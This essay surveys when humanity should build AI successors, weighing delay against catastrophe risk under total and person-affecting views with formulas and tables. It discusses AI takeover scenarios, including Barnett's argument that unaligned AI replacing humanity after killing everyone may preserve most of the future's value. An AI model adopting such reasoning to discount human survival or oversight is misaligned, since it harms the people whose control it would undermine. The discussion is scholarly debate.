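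Some experiments check a model's reports about its internal state. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into language models while they were running, then asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. Because Lindsey had chosen the concept, he could tell whether a model's report was accurate. But a system might report its internal states accurately and still feel nothing.

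Another approach is to find the right theory of consciousness in humans and apply it to machines. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a test of two leading theories on 256 people. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system influence one another as a whole. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance, and the results contradicted some predictions of each.

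The two theories can imply opposite conclusions about the same successor. A computer program could have a global workspace, and so be conscious according to global workspace theory, but supporters of integrated information theory hold that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran. Experiments on people can provide evidence against either theory, but because all the subjects have biological brains, the experiments can't show directly whether the same organisation in silicon would produce experience.

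In the worked example, a single test has to be right more than about 57 per cent of the time to be worth running. We can't say whether any existing test for consciousness is even that accurate. If a test were no better than a coin toss, running it would leave our confidence at 90 per cent and reduce the expected value from 0.90 to 0.891.

Replacing a doubtful design may not help either. The example assumed that the replacement's chance of being good was independent of the original's. But if the doubt is whether digital hardware can support experience, it applies to every digital design, whatever its software. We would need successors built differently, perhaps with living tissue or with hardware that works more like a brain.

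Even if we knew the successors would be conscious, we could still doubt the worth of their lives. They might suffer, or be content with an existence that most of us would consider empty. If we understood their minds well enough, we might be able to observe whether they suffer, but no measurement would tell us whether a contented but empty life is worth creating, because that is a moral question.

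### When learning ends and doubt remains

Suppose researchers have run every useful test and there is still a 10 per cent chance that the successors would be worthless. Waiting no longer has any option value, because no more evidence is coming. The choice is then between building, with an expected value of 0.90, and never building. Someone who thinks a future without successors would be worth more than 0.90 should never build, and everyone else should build now.

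In practice, people can rarely be sure of that. A new theory of consciousness might turn up next year, or in three centuries. Suppose that a breakthrough would let us build successors that were certain to be good. If its chance of arriving is *λ* a year, waiting for it is worth

*λ* / (*λ* + *h*)

which is the chance that the breakthrough comes before disaster does. This is more than 0.90 when *λ* is more than nine times *h*. With *h* at 0.1 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile if we expect a breakthrough within about 111 years on average.

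This result is awkward for anyone who wants a fixed stopping date. If we knew that *λ* would always stay above that level, we should wait for the breakthrough however long it took. Each year without one would be bad luck and give us no evidence about the next.

But nobody knows *λ*, and many years without a breakthrough would be evidence that it is low. Suppose our first estimate is 2 per cent a year, with low rates more likely than high ones (an exponential distribution, as before). After *t* such years, the estimate falls to 1/(50 + *t*). It drops below nine times *h* after about 61 years, and at that point we should stop waiting.

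If *h* is one in a million, the wait rises to about 111,000 years, compared with only 65 years for repeated testing at the same *h*. The wait is so much longer because a reliable test gives a result every time, whereas someone hoping for a breakthrough learns very little from another year without one. The wait for knowledge is therefore very long only if the yearly danger is tiny and the missing knowledge is of a kind that might arrive at any time or never.

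### The long reflection

Several philosophers have proposed that humanity should take a very long time to decide what to do with its future. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord divided humanity's strategy into three phases. Humanity first makes itself safe from existential risk, then uses a "long reflection" to work out what the best future would be, and only then starts to create that future. Ord proposed this order because people may not be able to revise what they do with the universe once they have begun.

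The philosopher William MacAskill has done as much as Ord to popularise the idea. In a description quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggests that people might improve their own thinking abilities to help with the task. It gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might have to wait, and creating AI successors is at least as hard to reverse.

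Ord has suggested that the reflection might last centuries or more, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million. If humanity faced only natural hazards, with a total risk of one in a million a year, 10,000 years of reflection would lose about 1 per cent of the future's expected value, and a million years would lose about 63 per cent. At today's level of risk, as Ord estimates it, humanity would have almost no chance of surviving even 10,000 years. So the second phase makes sense only after the first has succeeded, and a reflection of a million years would require protection from natural disasters as well as human-caused ones.

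Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the wait could be "as long as it needs to be", so it would end when people reached a result, not on a set date. He hopes for a consensus that people would still accept a thousand years later, one that follows the truth and doesn't merely reflect who has power at the time. If ethics is largely a matter of what people happen to want, he expects some disagreements never to go away. The aim would then be the best compromise people can achieve.

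Without the fallback, one stubborn disagreement could prolong the reflection for ever. But people would also need some way to tell a final compromise from a temporary one. Wald's rule says to stop when further thought is unlikely to change the decision by enough to justify the delay. To apply it, people could check whether new arguments still changed many minds, and whether groups that began far apart had converged. Neither sign is conclusive, because a society that has stopped listening to dissenters can agree for centuries without having found the truth.

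In the same interview, Ord described a future in which humanity follows a poor path for millions of years, always able to turn back but never doing so. He calls this a failure to achieve humanity's potential rather than an existential catastrophe, because no single event destroys that potential. A reflection that never ended would fit this description, since people could still decide to finish it at any time.

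Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, worried that the reflection would look more like today's tribal politics than like philosophy. Ord agreed that current political debate falls far short of what he has in mind. He took some comfort in how few people are fighting over the far future yet, which leaves room for careful discussion. But he expected the fighting to begin once people realised they could put their ideas into practice. He also accepted that market competition might prevent a reflection.

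The economist Robin Hanson rejects the proposal altogether in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He objects that irreversible change usually comes from many small choices that add up, and rarely from one big decision that everyone could agree to postpone. To prevent such change for thousands of years, a world government would have to control much of ordinary life. That government might also be reluctant to end the reflection if it would then lose its powers.

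A narrower version could avoid some of this by postponing only AI successors and the settlement of other stars, leaving language, customs and most technology to change freely. But people's values would then change too, and those who eventually made the decision might want things that horrify us. Ord would want to know whether they had changed their minds for good reasons. Hanson cares much less about keeping the future in line with today's values, so he sees less to gain from a period of reflection and is less willing to accept the controls needed to protect it.

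## Whether the stakes are as large as the argument assumes

On the total view, a long reflection or a long programme of safety research makes sense only if failure would lose far more than delay does. If cosmic expansion is the only source of loss from waiting, reducing transition risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years. That figure assumes that a failed transition loses the whole future. Bostrom's case for caution also assumes that the future will be very long and that today's choices will keep affecting it. Critics have challenged all of these assumptions. Most of their objections would shorten the optimal delay, and one could eliminate it.

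### A takeover that leaves a civilisation behind

The most direct challenge is Barnett's objection that AI systems which killed everyone could build a civilisation in our place. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". In another post, he compares unaligned AI systems with human children, to whom he would happily give some control of the future even if they didn't share his exact values. He considers the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

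In the comments on Barnett's essay, David Denkenberger, a researcher on global catastrophes, replied that this works only if the two futures would be almost exactly equal in value, which he considered extremely unlikely. He thought they would have to differ by less than one part in a billion, and probably by far less. On Barnett's figure of 10²³ future lives, a difference of one part in 12 trillion would be equivalent to eight billion lives.

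To put this in years, let *s* be the share of the future's value that would survive a takeover. If success is otherwise likely, a cut of one percentage point in the risk of takeover is worth

50 million × (1 − *s*) years

of delay, still counting only cosmic expansion. If a takeover would preserve 99 per cent of the value, that is 500,000 years. If it would preserve all but a millionth, it is 50 years. So if expansion were the only loss, Barnett would indeed need the two futures to be almost perfectly equal.

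The danger of dying out while we wait makes Barnett's objection much stronger. On Ord's estimate of human-made risk, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point justified about 15 years of delay if a takeover lost everything, but with *s* at 0.99 it justifies only about eight weeks. A plague that killed everyone would leave no machine civilisation behind, because, as Toby Tremlett pointed out in the same discussion, the AI systems would stop once the power stations failed. Someone who accepts Barnett's view should therefore fear a year of ordinary danger more than a small rise in the risk of takeover. The result is less extreme on Barnett's own estimate, which puts the chance that intelligent life dies out completely this century at around 1 per cent. A one-point cut in takeover risk would then justify about a year of delay.

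*s* is an average over everything that might follow a takeover. If there is an even chance that the machines would feel nothing, and otherwise their lives would be as good as those that success would have brought, *s* is 0.5. Someone who sees only a 5 per cent chance that the machines would not be conscious still can't put *s* above 0.95, unless they think a takeover might produce a better future than success would.

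A takeover might make the future better. Denkenberger gave a good reason to think that a takeover would make an enormous difference, but a weaker reason to think that the difference would be for the worse, which is that the vast majority of people expect it to be. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, asked whether the dinosaurs would have argued that their extinction was bad, even though it may have led to mammals and eventually to us. If *s* averages more than 1, preventing a takeover lowers the expected value of the future on the total view, and the case for waiting disappears.

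Not knowing what the machines would value isn't enough to support that conclusion. People who set out to build good successors are at least aiming at a valuable future, while systems that seized control might want almost anything and might not even build a civilisation. Dylan Richardson suggested in the comments that these systems' experience might consist of brief episodes that end with each task.

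Barnett then gave Denkenberger a different reason to think that little was at stake. Preventing a takeover today may not keep humans in control for billions of years. If they eventually lose control anyway, prevention only extends human rule, probably by a very short time on an astronomical scale. Denkenberger agreed that humanity will probably lose control in the end, but objected that Barnett was treating this as certain. He thought the stakes would still be astronomical even if the probability were 99.9999999 per cent.

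How long we should wait depends heavily on how likely humanity is to keep control for good if it averts a takeover now. Suppose that a takeover would preserve half the future's value. If that chance is 1 per cent, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 500,000 years, counting only the loss from later expansion. If the chance is one in a billion, the same reduction is worth a delay of about 18 days. The number of lives at stake is still enormous in the second case, but a month of delay also loses an enormous number.

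The total view, though, requires only that a good future last, whoever is in charge of it, and that may be more likely than permanent human control.

### A future that may be short

The philosopher David Thorstad questions how much future there is to lose. In *High risk, low reward*, he begins with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If we add up the centuries to come, each multiplied by the chance that humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

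*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If existential risk stays at 0.1 per cent per century, the expected value of the future is nearly a thousand times the value of a single century, but if it stays at 20 per cent, the expected value is only four times as much.

If Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe over the next century applied to every century, humanity's expected future would be five centuries, or about 550 years if we spread the risk evenly over time. One percentage point of added safety would then justify a delay of up to five and a half years, which is one per cent of 550. Bostrom's figure of ten million years comes from the same calculation with a future of a billion years.

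In this model, contrary to what we might expect, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high, because humanity will probably not survive the following centuries anyway. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent.

Thorstad also considers futures that get better with time. The value of a civilisation spreading through space in every direction might grow with the cube of the time elapsed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk was 20 per cent, and 75 billion times if it was 0.02 per cent. So growth can make the stakes astronomical, but only if the risk is low.

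Someone who thinks that the danger is high now and that the stakes are astronomical must therefore assume that the danger will end. The astronomer Carl Sagan described such a "time of perils", when a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent per century during this period and 0.01 per cent afterwards, and we can cut this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent. Thorstad calculates that the cut is worth 160 centuries like this one if the period lasts two centuries, three if it lasts twenty, and a tenth of one if it lasts fifty. For humanity to expect to survive a billion years, the later risk would have to be about one in ten million per century.

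Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk unconvincing. Humanity may become wiser, but he sees no trend strong enough to reduce the risk by the necessary factor. Richer societies may choose to spend more on safety, as in a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, but in that model the danger comes from consumption, while the risks that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but they would do less against engineered diseases or hostile AI, at least until the colonies were light years apart.

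In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, saying it is too complicated for one paper. When Riley Harris summarised the argument online, one reader objected that advanced AI is the main reason most people expect the danger to end. Another reader defended the omission and called the idea that a godlike, aligned AI will fix everything "severely unproven".

Successors might well end the danger. A successful transition would remove the risk from AI itself, which makes up more than half of Ord's one-in-six estimate. A superintelligence that controlled the world might also be able to stop anyone from building weapons that threatened everyone. But rival successors might invent worse weapons, and nobody has good evidence that successors would reduce the risk to one in ten million per century.

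But if only successors can end the danger, the long future gives us no reason to wait a long time before building them. On Ord's estimates, reducing the risk by one percentage point still justifies a delay of only about 15 years. Waiting many thousands of years makes sense only if people can first remove most of the danger themselves and then wait in safety, which is the order Ord proposed for the long reflection.

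The stakes can be large even if we aren't sure that people can lower the risk. Suppose we think it equally likely that the risk will stay at one in six per century for ever and that only natural hazards of one in a million a year will remain. The expected future is then about 500,000 years, nearly all of it from the optimistic view, and cutting the risk by a percentage point is worth about 9,500 years. If we give the optimistic view only a 1 per cent chance, the same cut is still worth about 117 years. Its value falls to five and a half years only if we are almost certain that the danger will stay constant.

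### Whether today's choices still matter in a million years

Barnett also doubts that anyone can know what a policy will do over billions of years, when experts disagree about what housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney (2020) turned this kind of doubt into a calculation. Tarsney asked whether, as we look further ahead, the amount that may be at stake grows faster than our ability to predictably affect it shrinks.

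In his main example, a donor gives $1 million to reduce existential risk. If the gift is decisive, a civilisation exists a thousand years from now that otherwise wouldn't. That difference lasts until some later event cancels it. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation, or, in the scenario where humanity died out, another species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. If such events happen at a rate of *r* a year, the chance that the difference survives for *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

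If the civilisation spreads in all directions at a steady speed, the number of stars it can use grows roughly with *t*³. Multiplying this growth by the exponential decline gives a curve that peaks after 3/*r* years and then falls, because exponential decline eventually outweighs cubic growth. If *r* is one in 100,000, the donor's influence is greatest after about 300,000 years and has almost gone after a million. Tarsney suggests that people who care about the long term should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years, not billions.

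The published version of the paper compares the gift with $1 million spent on vitamin A supplements, which would save about 333 lives. Tarsney deliberately made the comparison hard for the gift by assuming it raises humanity's chance of survival by only two parts in 100 trillion. Under that assumption, the gift does more good than the supplements only if *r* is below about 1.35 in 10,000 a year. If humanity never settles other stars, *r* has to be thousands of times lower.

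At a rate of 1.35 in 10,000 a year, a percentage point of safety is worth about 74 years of delay. At one in a million a year, it is worth about 10,000 years. The growth in the number of stars cancels out, as Bostrom's population figures did.

How much fading influence matters depends on what we are trying to change. Later governments can easily reverse a housing policy, but nobody can reverse extinction. Tarsney therefore thinks the best targets are outcomes where both success and failure would last. Human survival is a good candidate unless something else would soon take humanity's place. Charlie Guthmann made a related point in reply to Barnett, who had treated an asteroid strike as a clear case of astronomical loss. If aliens could use the space that humanity left behind, an asteroid strike would be a catastrophe of replacement too.

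Barnett's suggestion that humanity will lose control anyway also fits this model, as a high rate of cancelling events. Rejecting a delay on this ground requires arguing that the benefits of safer successors would fade quickly. That seems less likely for the values of a civilisation that can copy itself exactly than for the policies of a human government.

Tarsney doesn't recommend using a single value of *r*. He considers it overconfident to put the chance that humanity settles other stars below one in a thousand. He says the same about the chance that *r* is as low as one in a million if humanity does settle them. He also includes small chances of very fast travel and of stars that power vast numbers of simulated minds. Together, these chances make the long-term gift more than ten billion times as valuable as the short-term one, even though each optimistic assumption is probably false.

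### Tiny chances of vast gains

Tarsney was slightly uneasy about this result because it depends on minuscule probabilities. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks any chance of a vast enough gain, however tiny the chance, above a guaranteed modest gain. Expected-value reasoning is fanatical if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

The best-known illustration is Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But the mugger can keep raising the reward until it outweighs Pascal's doubts, at which point Pascal, by his own arithmetic, should hand over the wallet.

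The obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain why this isn't so simple in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They imagine someone who is certain to live one more year and can exchange that for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does giving up another thousandth of the remaining chance for a life ten times longer again. But after 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living at all, in return for a possible life of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

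Anyone who wants to avoid this ending must either refuse one of the trades, and so turn down a vastly larger prize because it is slightly less likely, or say that each trade is an improvement but the whole series isn't. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that the ways of avoiding fanaticism are worse than accepting it. Some of them make the right choice depend on things it can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

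To test roughly how much a choice depends on remote possibilities, Tarsney proposes asking how much probability we would have to ignore at the extremes before the answer changed. For the $1 million gift, he thinks the amount could be as little as one part in 10¹⁸, or one in 100 million on more hopeful assumptions.

Waiting to build AI successors looks much less fanatical at first than it does later. If a decade of research cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 4, it has a 6 per cent chance of preventing failure. People wear seat belts to guard against far smaller dangers. The charge of fanaticism becomes relevant later, when most of the risk has gone and further waiting reduces it by ever smaller amounts.

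In the example in which no stopping date was best, the remaining risk after *t* years was 0.1/(1 + *t*). Suppose we ignore any reduction in risk smaller than one in a million. If we decide one year at a time, we stop in about year 315, because waiting another year would reduce the risk by less than that. But waiting another thousand years from then would reduce it by about one in 4,000, well above the threshold. The answer therefore depends on whether we plan in years or in millennia, which can't be what matters.

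A more consistent rule would compare the threshold with all the remaining risk, because that is the most that further waiting could remove. Humanity would then wait about 100,000 years with a threshold of one in a million, or 99 years with one in a thousand. The rule prevents endless waiting, but its threshold is as arbitrary as the satisficer's.

### How much of the pressure to wait remains

These objections enormously change how much delay a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify, but they change the best time to build much less. The last column below uses the earlier example of steady progress, in which the transition risk starts at 10 per cent and halves about every seven years.

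| Assumptions | Delay worth one percentage point | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Only cosmic expansion; takeover loses everything | 50 million years | 177 years |
| Only cosmic expansion; takeover preserves 99% | 500,000 years | 131 years |
| Ord's human-made risk during the wait; takeover loses everything | 15 years | 27 years |
| Ord's human-made risk during the wait; takeover preserves 99% | 8 weeks | none |
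| One in six per century for ever | 5.5 years | 17 years |
| Tarsney's break-even rate of 1.35 in 10,000 a year | 74 years | 43 years |

If humanity faces a one-in-six risk every century forever, waiting thousands of years for a little more safety would be absurd. But in this example humanity should still wait 17 years, because early research removes risk much faster than other dangers add it. Fading influence also shortens the wait, to decades at Tarsney's break-even rate, but it doesn't remove the reason to do the first few years of safety work.

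Barnett's objection removes the pressure to wait altogether if a takeover would be, on average, at least as good as success, whatever the other dangers. In this example, it also does so if a takeover would preserve more than about 93 per cent of the future's value and Ord's estimate of human-made risk is right. But if cosmic expansion is the only loss from waiting, the best wait is more than a century even if a takeover would preserve 99 per cent of that value.

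Thorstad's objection also makes the interests of people alive today a larger share of what is at stake. If humanity can expect only another 550 years at roughly its present population, about one in eight of all the people who will live from now on are already alive. A delay that most of these people would not survive is then much harder to justify by the interests of those who might come later.

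## If only people now alive count

On the person-affecting view, the main loss from waiting is the people who die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI successors able to cure ageing might have saved most of them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out what follows if only people now alive count. He compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation on a patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a risk for nothing.

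### Building now or never

Bostrom starts with only two options. If nobody ever builds superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If somebody builds it successfully, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that building it kills everyone at once, building raises life expectancy when

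(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The result depends on defeating ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the highest risk worth taking would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

The result also depends on who gets the treatments. In a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter supposed that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest worthwhile risk would be about one in 80,000.

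Another commenter pointed out that the model gives the same value to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97 per cent of people die so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. He also said that reading the model as showing a 97 per cent risk to be "acceptable" would be misleading, because the model leaves out too much.

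### How long to wait

In the next model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. It starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40 before the launch, and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person can expect to live another

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

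years. The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

This is almost the marginal rule, with *h* at 2.5 per cent a year. The small correction, *m*₁, accounts for the fact that people also get some value from the years they spend waiting.

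If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent of its current level each year, people should build successors once it falls to about 19 per cent. In the earlier example, where the risk started at 10 per cent and *h* was 0.1 per cent, the best wait on the total view was 23 years. If only people now alive count, they should build at once, because the risk is already below 19 per cent.

These are some of Bostrom's best waits:

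| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | none | never build |
| 0.1% | none | none | none | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

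(The figure of 31.4 years corrects a misprint, which a commenter found by running the model again.)

As on the total view, the longest waits are justified when research progresses at an intermediate rate. If research is very slow, waiting is justified only when the starting risk is extreme, because otherwise people die faster than the risk falls.

"Never" appears only in the top right corner. If the risk is 95 per cent and no research can reduce it, building still offers a 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years. That averages 70 years, more than the 40 that people already have. At a 99 per cent risk, the average is only 14 years. So the person-affecting view can imply never building successors, but only when the risk is very high and research cannot reduce it.

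One commenter suspected that the model would nevertheless postpone the launch forever. The model counts only people alive at the time, and births and deaths keep their average remaining life at 40 years, so a recommended wait of three years should still be three years a year later. But the risk falls during that year, which shortens the wait to two years. The level of risk at which to launch depends only on death rates and the pace of research, so it is the same for every generation that shares those figures.

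More seriously, the model makes people die too fast. It converts an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of death each year, which for today's population would mean about 560,000 deaths a day. The real number, which Bostrom himself gives, is 170,000 a day, or about 0.75 per cent of the population a year. The real death rate among people now alive starts low and climbs as they age.

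The assumed death rate matters for short waits. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and research that cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait in the model is eight months. With realistic death rates, it is roughly a decade, and people would launch at a risk of about 7 per cent instead of 19. This difference is a good reason to heed Bostrom's warning against fixating on his exact numbers.

### Discounting, better lives and fear of loss

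At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as one of 40. If the choice is between building now and never building, this discounting lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

The waits also get longer. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and research that cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and falls by only 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is 825 years. This is in practice another "never", because at the model's death rate only about nine of today's eight billion people would still be alive by then.

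If life after a successful launch is also better, people have more reason to hurry. When it is twice as good, the 11.3 years fall to 6.7, and when it is ten times as good they fall to 4.1. But however good life becomes, the wait never falls below about 3.6 years. A bigger prize makes it worse to die before the launch, but it also makes it worse to spoil the launch by rushing. (If the improvement is large enough, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life soon.)

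Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would flip a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately. He takes a typical measure of this reluctance from health economics and adds it to the 3 per cent discount rate and the doubled quality of life. In the same example, the best wait becomes 8.4 years, and people launch when the risk is 20.6 per cent.

A one in five chance of killing everyone is still very high. Even the total view can permit sizeable risks, and in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. But the person-affecting models often permit risks several times as high.

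### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom divides the wait in two because he expects safety research to speed up once there is a system to study. The first part lasts until someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The second is a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely.

In one scenario, AGI already exists and research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for one year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent from then on. With the same discounting, quality of life and risk aversion as before, the best pause is just under four months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent or more. Each pause ends exactly when the rate of risk reduction drops. A 1.3-year pause roughly halves the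 risk, from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent or from 50 per cent to about 26 per cent.

Suppose instead that AGI is ten years away and that research cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. If the risk is 20 per cent today and people could develop AGI as fast as they liked, the best strategy in the model is to develop it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch 8.7 years earlier than if development took its normal course and they didn't pause.

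The plan works only if people can stop when they get there. If they hurried and then failed to pause, they would face the full 20 per cent risk, instead of the roughly 12 per cent they would have faced by taking the ten years. Bostrom says that no company now has a lead of more than a few months, so a company that paused alone could not pause for long. He also lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire.

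The best pause also depends on how likely people are to die while they wait. If the arrival of AGI doubled death rates, perhaps through new weapons or a war, the best pause in the first scenario would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months for a starting risk of 20 per cent. Better medicine would lengthen the best pause. If people expected ordinary research to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, they could put off superintelligence for 50 years with no greater risk of dying first than they now face over ten years.

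Some commenters objected that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, even though it could greatly change the answer. Another, quetzal_rainbow, argued that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) offers the same benefit without the risk of killing everyone. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify slower AI development. He thought current cryonics methods might already preserve people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone signs up.

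### Testing before the launch

In the models so far, people know the risk and watch it fall, but in Bostrom's last model they don't know it. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of failing the test, so passing once is only weak evidence of safety, but a very dangerous system will probably fail repeatedly.

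People then choose a policy that depends on the results. In the scenario where AGI already exists, they wait 1.4 years on average if the true risk started at 1 per cent, and 8.9 years if it started at 99 per cent.

Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause to see what the tests add. In that scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. In a similar scenario where research stays faster for longer, the tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, while the average risk rises slightly, from 15.4 per cent to 16.9. In both scenarios, people gain about 3 or 4 per cent in expected utility, Bostrom's measure of how good the outcome is for them.

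### Whose interests, and which ones

People now alive don't all have the same interest in speed. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. Many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this would usually make the best launch date earlier.

One reply is that people over 70 have already had a full life, so the young, who have time to wait, should count for more. Bostrom thinks this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

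The LessWrong critics mostly objected to measuring people's interests in years of life. Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and the world they live in to be one they understand. Bostrom answered that people love their parents as well as their children, so concern for family can favor building AI sooner as well as waiting. He set aside the wish for humanity to survive, leaving it for a separate analysis that he hasn't written.

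Even a weak wish to help future generations makes a big difference to the launch date. One commenter reran the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for that purpose. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and research that cuts it by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They would still expect to live about 1,000 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. Every launch date in the table became at least four years later.

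Another critic, habryka, called the person-affecting view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He argued that, under it, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom's numbers give this some support. A 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years has an expected value of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have without it, so on this view a generation with such a chance should take it even if failure meant extinction.

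He also expected almost any politician to call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Bostrom replied that governments follow no single moral theory but behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. A commenter who sided with Bostrom cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The models are misleading even if neither side is entirely right, because if people care at all about humanity's survival, the best date is later than the one Bostrom calculates. He doesn't deny this.

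In the same discussion, Bostrom said he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He treats it as one view in what he calls a moral parliament, in which a person unsure about ethics gives several theories a share of the vote.

The user cousin_it objected that the models treat death as the worst possible outcome, when a badly built superintelligence, or one that obeyed a few cruel owners, might keep people alive in misery. Even for people who care only about themselves, such outcomes can justify waiting longer or never building one, as they can on the total view.

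### How much risk a year of waiting is worth

Barnett, who wants faster AI development, gives a simpler calculation. If a ten-year pause halved a 2 per cent risk of extinction, it would save 1 per cent of humanity on average, or about 80 million people. But about 680 million people would die during those ten years.

On these figures, the pause causes more deaths than it prevents if AI would have prevented more than about one in eight of the deaths. The years needed to develop and test new medicines make little difference, because a ten-year pause would delay the medicines by ten years whenever they were due, and a similar number of people would die in the gap. But the result depends heavily on the 2 per cent risk. If the risk started at 20 per cent and the pause halved it, the pause would save about 800 million people.

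The calculation also counts every death equally. That is reasonable if AI would give everyone another thousand years. If AI would only cure some diseases, the people who die during a pause, most of them old, would lose far fewer years than the children an AI catastrophe would kill.

We can express such comparisons as a rate, the extra risk of catastrophe someone would accept to avoid one year of delay. If all deaths count equally and AI would prevent them all, the rate is the share of people who die each year, about 0.75 per cent.

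In online debates about slowing AI, people have named rates from 1 per cent to 0.002 per cent. One participant thought common sense supported something near 1 per cent, because societies spend so much on health care and so little on preventing extinction. Another thought common sense and his own considered view both supported about 0.1 per cent, partly because a war or a plague might strike during a delay. If human deaths were the only loss from waiting, his rate would be 0.002 per cent. A third guessed society would accept about 0.01 per cent.

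The last column below uses the earlier example, in which the risk starts at 10 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. People stop waiting when another year of research would reduce the risk by less than their rate.

| Risk accepted to avoid a year's delay | Delay worth one percentage point | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | none |
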